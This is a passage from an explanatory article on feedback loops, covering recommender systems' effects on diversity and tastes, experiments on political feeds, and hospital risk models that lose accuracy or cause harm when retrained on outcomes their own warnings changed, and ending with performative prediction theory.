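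The Gini coefficient also measures variety poorly. Someone who buys coffee and tea five times each has a coefficient of 0. If they also buy eight other products once each, it rises to 0.36, which counts as less diverse. Because the counts cover a person's whole history, unchanging habits can look like narrowing. A shopper who chooses coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% might score 0 after buying each once, but will score about 0.3 after 100 purchases.

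On Amazon, collective concentration generally increased with adoption. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full adoption. The increase was sharpest with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2, and with these three the average similarity between users more than doubled. They also covered the least of the catalogue in the initial tests, at 2%, 7% and 4% of items, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. The main danger seems to be a recommender that starts by suggesting a few dozen products to everyone. SGL, the most accurate of the eight on Amazon, also had the widest coverage.

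On Last.fm, collective concentration changed little with adoption, and similarity rose by at most 15%. In both data sets, concentration grew more slowly over time, so the simulated loop levelled off before everyone converged on the same few items.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, concluded that the loop increases individual diversity. It used only the Amazon data, with 2,191 users and seven recommenders, and based this conclusion on diversity at the end of the run. Full adoption lowered the individual Gini coefficient by 11% (LightGCN, a network-based method) to 35% (NeuMF). There was almost no change for people who bought little.

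In that version, similarity depended heavily on the recommender, rising by up to 110% with LightGCN and falling by up to 33% with NeuMF. LightGCN ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and because each list had 20 items, every user got the same list. The Amazon gains in individual diversity were larger and more consistent in 2025 than in 2026. The two versions share only four recommenders and also differ in their users and in how much past data each retraining uses, so it is unclear which of these changes explains the difference.

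### What platforms have measured

The Spotify experiment that Holtz and colleagues analysed produced the reverse of the diversity paradox. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify recommended podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never played one on the service. Half the groups of users got suggestions based on the music they listened to. The other half got the most popular podcasts among people of their own age, gender and country.

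Holtz and colleagues found that personalised suggestions increased podcast plays by 28.90%. Among people who played any podcast, individual diversity across 13 categories was 11.51% lower with personalisation. Personalisation also drew in new listeners, so listeners with and without it are not strictly comparable, but a separate estimate for people who would have listened anyway also showed a fall. Diversity across users rose by 5.96%, meaning that listeners' mixes of categories differed more from the average mix. Collective diversity also increased, and the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most played podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

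Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the two weeks, so the experiment tested personalisation without the feedback loop. The effects shrank quickly after the experiment ended.

A larger and more recent experiment comes from Netflix. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared subscribers whose recommendation algorithms Netflix had frozen with others who received every update over 60 days in early 2025. The experiment covered 8.56 million people. Concentration was measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each title's squared share:

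HHI = Σⱼ sⱼ²

For the two songs in the music app, the index would be 0.5 if plays were equal and about 0.85 if they were split 92 to 8. The updates lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers watched 1.2% more distinct titles. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mainly to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half gained almost nothing.

Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to tell who would enjoy something else. Better algorithms need less data per title, so they can match more titles to the right viewers, though the least popular titles still generate too little data. If this explanation is right, engineers can use better algorithms to weaken the popularity loop without deliberate exploration, but only for items that already have a modest audience.

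*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a person's viewing history keeps them seeing the same kind of video, though it measured political slant rather than diversity. The study used viewing histories from 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One account then continued with the next 60 videos the person had actually watched, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations from the sidebar or homepage.

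The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest partisan viewers. The accounts' viewing did not grow more extreme over the 60 videos. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, and far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. Homepage suggestions took longer to change, especially for accounts with a long history. Unlike the users in Noordeh and colleagues' simulation, then, a YouTube user could apparently change what the site recommended by watching something else. However, the real people had also been exposed to YouTube's recommendations, so the comparison cannot show what they would have watched without any.

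### Why short experiments and long simulations can both be right

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. Spotify compared personalised lists with popular ones, and moving away from a shared list of hits naturally spreads listening across more items. Netflix compared newer algorithms with slightly older ones, while Chaney and colleagues used an ideal ranking that no company has.

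In model-based estimates from *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), the effect of Netflix's recommender on engagement and diversity depends on the system it is compared with. Replacing the current system with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12%, and replacing it with matrix factorisation would cut it by 4%. Either change would greatly reduce the diversity of what people watch. A random ranking would cut engagement by 16% and barely improve diversity. Most of the simulations use matrix factorisation, so some of the narrowing they report may be due to older methods.

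A short experiment can also miss a slow loop. If a loop reduced individual diversity by 0.5% a month, the total reduction would be about 11% after two years but only about 0.25% after two weeks. The two-week figure is well within the margin of error of the Spotify result, which was roughly one percentage point even with more than 850,000 users.

A longer experiment could still fail to detect the decline if both groups were affected. In Barlacchi and colleagues' 2026 simulation, individual diversity falls similarly over time at every adoption rate. An experiment inside that simulated world comparing people who follow recommendations with people who don't would correctly show that the followers have more diverse histories, but not that everyone's diversity was falling.

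Groups in a recommender experiment usually share data. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, point out that companies test a new recommender on users whose behaviour the existing one has already shaped. The new version often serves only a small group, so most of the incoming data still reflects the old one. They report that such tests tend to underestimate the new version.

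Simulations can run for years and keep every condition separate, but their users follow fixed rules. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers accept recommendations at a constant rate no matter how repetitive the list becomes, and they can't leave for another shop. On Netflix, by contrast, people can search for a title or watch nothing, and the catalogue keeps changing.

### Videos that found an audience

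Ordinary experiments are especially bad at measuring what happens to items nobody sees. If one group's recommender explores and helps a new video find an audience, the video also becomes popular in the control group. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users into groups. Users were recommended only their own group's videos. Each group had the same percentage of the platform's videos as of its users (5% of each, for example), so exploration was as intense as it would be across the whole platform.

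In one group, the recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received a certain number of positive responses, and Su and colleagues counted only the responses it received after that. Over three months, the number of videos with more than 10,000 such responses was 48% higher than in the control group, and the number with more than 10 million was 54% higher. Evidently, many videos that the usual system would have left obscure could attract a large audience, which is strong evidence that the ordinary record had understated their appeal.

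Exploration can reduce engagement in the short run, because people often respond less to unfamiliar items. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that boosting little-known products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao brought no significant gain in discovery and put engagement at risk. Instead, showing products that the ranking model had scored highly but never displayed increased the number of new categories users discovered by 3.47%, with no loss of engagement. This method helps items that the model already rates well, but an item with a mistakenly low score would still never appear.

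## How recommendations can change what people want

A recommender may change people's tastes as well as distort the record of them. If watching cooking videos makes someone more interested in cooking, they click on more of those videos, and the recommender shows them still more. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled this loop mathematically and worked out when it would make a person's interest change without limit.

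### Interest as a number that moves

In their model, a user has an interest μₜ(a) in each item a at time t, where an item can be one video or a whole category. The number is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not, and it can change each time the recommender shows the item. The distance between the user's present and starting interests is

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √( Σₐ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))² )

If interest in one item rises by 3 and interest in another falls by 4, the distance is 5.

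Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to eventually pass any given limit. It is strongly degenerate if the distance is also certain to eventually stay beyond any given limit. A number that goes up or down by 1 on each toss of a fair coin is weakly but not strongly degenerate, because it eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting point but keeps coming back.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish "echo chamber" from "filter bubble", terms that many writers use interchangeably. They define an echo chamber as the effect of repeated exposure on the user's interest, and a filter bubble as just the recommender's narrow selection of items. To study the echo chamber alone, they assume that the recommender shows a single item forever, so that only the user's reaction to it matters.

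They prove two theorems about this case. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that the next step is not upward when interest is μ, and let f̄(μ) be the average step. Weak degeneracy follows if there is some level μ° such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°

together with a technical condition that these probabilities vary continuously. In words, interest above the level can always rise further, and interest below it can always fall further. Within any fixed range there is then some chance of a run of steps long enough to leave it, and given endless time such a run will happen.

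Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. No step may exceed some fixed size, and the average step must point outwards at both extremes:

f̄(μ) > ε for all high enough μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all low enough μ

for some ε above zero. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't return.

### From mild liking to near-certain clicks

For their simulations, Jiang and colleagues chose a simple rule. A user clicks on an item with probability φ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Interest rises by δ after a click and falls by δ if the user sees the item without clicking. The average step is therefore

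δφ(μ) − δ(1 − φ(μ)) = δ tanh(μ/2)

With δ = 0.01, an item that starts at an interest of 0.5 follows this average path:

| Interest | Click rate | Average step per showing | Showings needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.0024 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.0046 | about 145 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.0076 | about 310 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0096 | about 530 |

Growth speeds up to a steady 0.01 per showing because a user who likes the item more clicks more often. An item that starts at −0.5 declines in the same way, and its click rate falls from 38% to 2%.

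Luck matters only when a person's initial interest in an item is near zero. Under this rule, the probability that interest ends up climbing is roughly the normal probability Φ(μ₀/√δ), which is 50% if interest starts at 0, 84% if it starts at 0.1, and almost 100% if it starts at 0.5. Someone almost indifferent to an item could come to love it or hate it depending on a little early luck.

Infinite interest means only that the click rate approaches 100%. But this unbounded scale makes the distance measure hard to interpret, because a rise in interest from 4 to 40 counts ten times as much as a rise from 0.4 to 4 but adds less than two percentage points to the click rate.

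### Items whose interest doesn't run away

In the simulations, each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Jiang and colleagues state that, by the strong theorem, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. This is wrong for items with a negative δ, which are about half of them.

For these items, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, as when someone tires of a repeated joke. The average step is still δ tanh(μ/2), but δ is negative, so the step has the opposite sign to μ and interest drifts back towards zero. This is a balancing loop, and it doesn't meet the strong theorem's condition on the average step.

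The weak theorem still applies, because a long run of unlikely steps is always possible. But with δ = −0.01, interest would be within 0.2 of zero about 95% of the time, and would take an average of around 10²³ showings to rise from 0 to 1. Weak degeneracy can therefore hold for a user whose interest, in practice, stays close to zero.

### Five recommenders compared

A recommender that chooses among many items controls how fast the user's interest in each item changes. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, showing five items at each of 5,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest degeneration.

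| Recommender | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ, which it knows exactly |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from the values that fit each item's record |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Any it has never shown, then those with the highest upper estimates of the click rate |
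| Random | Any five |

With every recommender except Random, both the showings and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items.

Accuracy speeds up degeneration because a more accurate recommender shows the same few items more often. The Oracle has direct access to the user's preferences, so it keeps showing what the user likes best, and each showing shifts those preferences further. The Random recommender shows each item only about 250 times in 5,000 steps, less than half as often as the item in the example needed. Thompson sampling and UCB have to learn preferences from clicks, so they use some showings on other items.

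The Oracle is slower than the Optimal Oracle because it ignores the size of δ. It drops liked items with negative δ as the user's interest in them fades, and settles on whichever liked items the user keeps growing more interested in. These have a typical δ of about 0.005, while the Optimal Oracle's five items average about 0.0094. By the model's arithmetic, the Oracle moves the user about 60% as fast.

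Jiang and colleagues also say the Optimal Oracle maximises clicks in the long term, which doesn't fit their own rule. The Optimal Oracle ignores the user's starting interest, so interest in about half of the items it shows starts below zero and falls until the user almost never clicks on them. The paper's plots show interest in its items moving in both directions. The Oracle's items all end up with click rates near 100%, so the Oracle should collect about twice as many clicks as the Optimal Oracle in the long run, while changing the user more slowly.

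### When exploration makes things worse

Exploration, which corrects mistaken records in lending and policing, can speed up the loop in recommendation. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's ranking, degeneration became faster because the noise occasionally moved up an item with a lower starting interest but a larger δ. After enough showings, that item overtook the earlier top items and stayed on top. Adding more noise slowed degeneration again by spreading the showings more widely.

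A larger pool of items slows the recommenders that explore but speeds up both oracles. With 10,000 items, UCB needs 2,000 steps just to show each item once, while the Optimal Oracle has more items with a large δ to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues' preferred remedy is to keep adding items to the pool, so that no item has to appear very often. They let the number of items be 100 + 5t^η after t steps and ran the simulation for 10,000 steps. With η = 0.5, the pool grew to 600 items, and degeneration roughly halted under Random and UCB. Thompson sampling needed η = 1, or about 50,000 items. Degeneration continued under both oracles at every growth rate, since they can keep showing the same few items however many new ones arrive.

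They argue that if the pool of items grows slower than linearly over time, the recommender must show at least one item infinitely often. This claim is too strong, because a recommender could show each new item more times than the last, then drop it permanently. Slow growth only means that no fixed limit on showings can hold for every item.

A more practical difficulty is that the model treats interests in different items as independent. A video site gains new football clips every minute, but if each clip strengthens the same interest in football, the relevant pool is the list of topics, which hardly grows.

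### Why click data cannot show that tastes have changed

All of this assumes that showing someone an item changes their interest in it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden, and that studying the loop in practice would require a good stand-in for them. Clicks are the obvious candidate, but they depend on what people are shown as well as on what interests them.

Suppose a viewer plays 40% of the baking videos in a feed and 10% of the grilling videos, and these rates never change. At first, half of the cooking videos are about baking, so the viewer plays 25% of all cooking videos. The recommender learns the difference and makes nine in ten of them about baking. The viewer now plays

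0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%

If the feed also contains twice as many cooking videos as before, the number of cooking videos played nearly triples. The record appears to show a growing interest in cooking, although the viewer's tastes have not changed.

Comparing finer categories helps, but some finer difference always remains, such as the presenter or the length of the video. To estimate a shift in preferences from choices, statistical methods must assume how preferences produce choices. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this assumption explicit by treating as known the probability that a user with given preferences will pick each item from a given list. If that assumption is wrong, a change in mood or in the quality of the list can look like a change in taste.

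The bedtime-reminder experiment on the Chinese video platform shows the problem in real data. Luo and colleagues split the number of plays into two factors:

plays = videos recommended × share of those played

In the eight weeks after the campaign, users in the boosted group played 8.8% more games videos than the control group, and their feeds contained 6.8% more of them. Roughly four-fifths of the increase in plays came from having more games videos in the feed. The recommender didn't cause all of that increase in exposure, because people who stay longer scroll past more videos of every kind.

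If the reminder clips had worked like advertisements and made people keener on celebrities, the share played should have risen most in the categories popular with fans of celebrity content. Recommendations had shifted most towards those categories, but the rise in the share played did not clearly follow that pattern (p = 0.23). Better matching within each category, as with the baking videos, would explain a rise in almost every category.

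This suggests that the recommender discovered existing tastes rather than creating new ones, though Luo and colleagues cannot fully rule out that the clips made people more willing to watch in general. They also report that recommendations of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, which they interpret as a sign that the recommender was learning. The differences between those groups of users were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence.

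Users may also be learning what they already like. Someone who tries opera and loves it may have acquired a new taste or discovered an existing one, and the clicks look the same either way. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models preference discovery and finds that people learn more when their experiences vary independently. If every cooking video in a feed has the same funny presenter, for example, the viewer can't tell whether they like cooking or the presenter. A recommender that narrows the feed could therefore leave people mistaken about their tastes without changing those tastes.

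### Experiments that asked people directly

Surveys measure attitudes without relying on clicks. The best recent experiments that use surveys concern political opinions rather than interests such as games or cooking, but they do test whether a feed can change its readers' attitudes.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some lists had two videos from each side of the debate, while others had three from the side of the video just watched and one from the opposing side.

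With slanted lists, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives than with balanced lists. Yet policy attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the same experiment, one of three. From the viewing records alone, someone might have concluded that the slanted lists were making people more partisan.

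Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, so the experiments cannot rule out effects that take longer to appear. Even in that short time, the choice of the first video affected the attitudes of moderates. The mix of recommendations afterwards had much less effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found clearer effects over about seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an overall index of policy and news opinions 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. For instance, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on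 the chronological feed. Party allegiance and hostility between parties did not change.

For people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. In a smaller sample, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%.

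The opinions changed, but whether they stay changed may depend partly on continued exposure. The two groups of users may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, because X showed the algorithmic feed by default and users on the chronological feed had chosen it.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Seeing more of these posts made people feel about 2 points colder towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer made them feel about 2 points warmer, according to Northeastern University.

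In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The effect on the full index of hostility was only 0.03 standard deviations, and seven of the ten main outcomes showed no significant change. The browser extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

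Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarisation from chronological feeds or from fewer posts by like-minded sources. The newer results show that the content of a feed can change attitudes, at least slightly. They show no sign of the steady drift in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, where an interest that has begun to run away keeps moving at an almost constant speed. At that constant speed, an effect of about 2 points after ten days would be many times larger after several months, but Stray and colleagues found an effect of 1.5 points. This comparison is only a hint, because the feeds in the two studies differed so much, but Stray and colleagues also suspect that their participants had already settled at a new level.

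### Interests that wear out

Evidence from music also suggests that liking doesn't keep growing with exposure. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025), which analyses listening records from the streaming service Deezer, reviews research in which people's liking for a song grows over several hearings, peaks, and then declines as they tire of it. Someone who has played a song only a few times may therefore dislike it or may not yet have heard it often enough to like it, and someone who has played it many times may have loved it months ago but be sick of it now.

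Jiang and colleagues' own appendix allows for interests that settle. In a simpler version of their model without chance,

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

interest grows without limit if k is positive, but settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2 it settles at 2, wherever it started. Neither version reproduces a rise followed by a fall, since that would need the effect of a showing to depend on how many came before. The theorems show what follows from each kind of reaction but not which kind real people have.

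People can also respond to being influenced. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that recommendations affect their opinions and consume less as a result. These users can limit or prevent an unwanted shift in their opinions while still getting some benefit from the service.

A recommender could also be designed to leave users' interests unchanged. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) assumes that people's preferences move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they don't. In that model, a recommender can easily please a single user by repeating any item they already lean towards, but the repetition changes their preferences. The paper gives a method for choosing a mix of items that keeps preferences roughly where they began. The method works only if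 the available content is varied enough and the user's initial preferences are known. It may no longer be possible to find out the initial preferences of someone who has used a recommender for years.

Testing whether recommendations change interests would take an experiment in two stages. In the first, a platform would show randomly chosen users more of one category for several months. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* describes a similar but shorter experiment at Netflix, in which the recommendations for eight groups of about a million users each contained extra titles of one kind, such as films or unscripted shows, for five weeks. In the second stage, which the Netflix experiment did not include, every group would see the same titles in the same positions, so that the recommender could not use what it had learned. Any difference in what the groups then chose would have to come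 from the users, but the platform would also need surveys to distinguish changed tastes from newly discovered ones.

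## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Recommenders may change their users by accident, but hospitals use risk predictions to change patients' outcomes. When a hospital succeeds, the patient's record shows a different outcome from the one the model predicted, and the next model trains on that record.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can distort medical records even before a hospital deploys a model. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of these models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others.

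Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the model and sent these patients home would have taken away the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who dies than for one who survives, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The researchers still chose logistic regression, because they could find its asthma weight and correct it by hand. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained.

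Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too got earlier or more aggressive care.

The pattern came from doctors' usual practice and not from a model's predictions, so there was no feedback loop. A loop begins when a model's warnings change who gets treatment.

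### How a successful warning disappears from the data

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a certain pattern of test results, and 400 of them die under ordinary care. A model trained on these records predicts a 40% risk of death for patients with this pattern. The hospital gives extra treatment to anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, and deaths among these patients fall to 100 a year.

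Staff then retrain the model on that year's records. It now predicts a 10% risk for patients with the pattern, so the next year's patients get no extra treatment and 400 of them die. When staff retrain the model again, the warning returns. The hospital therefore treats the pattern as dangerous every other year, although the risk under ordinary care never changes.

Keeping all the old records makes the swings smaller. The predicted risk then goes from 40% to 25%, 20%, 17.5% and 22%, and gradually settles near 20%. But the hospital still gives the extra treatment in only about two years out of three, because that is the mix of years that produces an average death rate of 20%:

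2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40% = 20%

### Retraining in simulated hospitals

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process with records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two American hospital systems. They split the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period, and simulated its use in the next. When the model correctly predicted a death, staff had a fixed chance of preventing it. If they succeeded, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from death to survival. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records.

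Vaid and colleagues tried chances from 5% to 75%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe would be harmed by neglect, and they set the alarm threshold so the model would catch 90% of deaths.

Even when staff prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, a single retraining lowered the model's specificity from 44% to 27%. Specificity is the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, so false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two retrainings, so the loop damaged the model but did not run away.

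The drop is surprisingly large for such a small intervention, and the assumed neglect may explain part of it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would die. A model with the starting accuracy correctly flags 90 of them and correctly clears 396 survivors. Preventing 5% of the flagged deaths removes four or five deaths from the records, while 1% neglect adds about four among patients who looked healthy. To keep catching 90% of deaths, staff would have to set the alarm threshold low enough to catch some of these added deaths. Vaid and colleagues describe the comparison model as having no real-world impact, which suggests it involved no neglect. If so, much of the drop at the lowest setting could come from neglect rather than successful warnings.

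One model can also spoil the training data for another. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data for a new mortality model, 404 followed an acute kidney injury. When staff used an earlier model to predict kidney injuries and prevented half of those it correctly predicted, 185 of the 404 deaths no longer appeared in the data, and the new model's specificity was 54% instead of 63%.

The final version of the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after its first retraining, and a mortality model built after the kidney model was in use lost between 8% and 15%. Two models running at once reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the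 other prediction out of date.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies in the retraining simulations. One marked the data of each patient for whom staff had acted on a prediction, and the other removed those patients. Neither fully restored the specificity. Removing patients also discards many of the high-risk cases that are most important for the model to recognise. Both remedies depend on knowing when a prediction changed someone's care. Vaid urges hospitals to start tracking this promptly in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The patients' records were real, but the interventions were simulated, so the study cannot show how much any working hospital model has deteriorated.

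### Pessimistic forecasts that confirm themselves

The loop works differently when a forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis.

Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from 100 patients with the same worrying brain scan. All 100 die, and the scan seems to predict death perfectly. The record would look the same if 30 of them could have recovered with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy transformative if it changes the outcome and operative if it changes only how the outcome comes about. Here the prophecy would be transformative for those 30 patients and operative for the other 70, but nobody could tell which patients were which.

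This is harder to notice than the lender's problem of selective labels, because a lender knows that it has no repayment records for the people it refused. The hospital has an outcome for every patient, and each one seems to confirm the forecast.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of venovenous ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and can cause serious complications, so a hospital might refuse it to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model might predict less than that for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, their survival could get even worse. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because it wouldn't be giving them the treatment.

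### A harmful model that looks more accurate

Hospitals often check a deployed model by measuring whether it still predicts well. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this check can give the wrong answer. (The journal *Patterns* published the final version in 2025.)

In one example, a medical centre wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

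The following numbers are hypothetical. There are 1,000 patients of each kind, radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, and the centre treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model causes 200 extra deaths within six months. Its AUC improves because more patients with fast-growing tumours now die, and it already ranked those patients lower.

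A rise in AUC can be a good or bad sign, depending on the earlier treatment policy and on who gets treated under the new one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Model directs treatment to | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
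| High-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes that the new policy changed some outcomes. In numerical experiments with plausible treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. They didn't estimate how common such models are in hospitals, where doctors' earlier decisions were rarely so uniform.

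Calibration is more informative. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% of them now survive, so the centre could notice that something had changed.

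Retraining on the new records would remove this clue. The model would learn to predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, the centre would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 30% of the patients would survive. The model would then be calibrated but still harmful. A model that predicted survival separately with and without radiotherapy would reveal the mistake, but the centre would need data on both options to build one.

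### A general theory of such loops

Economists worried about similar problems long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that forecasters could account for a forecast's effect on the outcome. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must remain correct after it is published.

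In the hospital with the 20% treatment threshold, no prediction comes true because the death rate doesn't change continuously with the predicted risk. Any predicted risk of 20% or more leads to a death rate of 10%, and any lower prediction leads to a death rate of 40%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a lender charges a high interest rate because it predicts a default, and the rate makes the borrower default. Their main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data after an organisation deploys a model with parameters θ. The map covers changes in people's features as well as in outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms to qualify for follow-up care.

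Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, or penalty, that the model receives on a data point z. Repeated retraining means finding the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over data from D(θ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. An optimal point is the model with the lowest loss on its own data:

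θ(optimal) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

Checking whether a deployed model is a stable point means comparing it with other models on the data it produced, whereas checking whether it is an optimal point means evaluating each model on the data that model would itself produce. An organisation can check stability with its current records, but to check optimality it would have to know how the world would respond to models it has never deployed.

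In the basic theory, deploying the same model always leads to the same data distribution, whatever came before. This assumption fits loans and long illnesses poorly, because past decisions there have lasting effects. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) therefore uses an extended version in which the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution.

### When retraining settles and when it runs away

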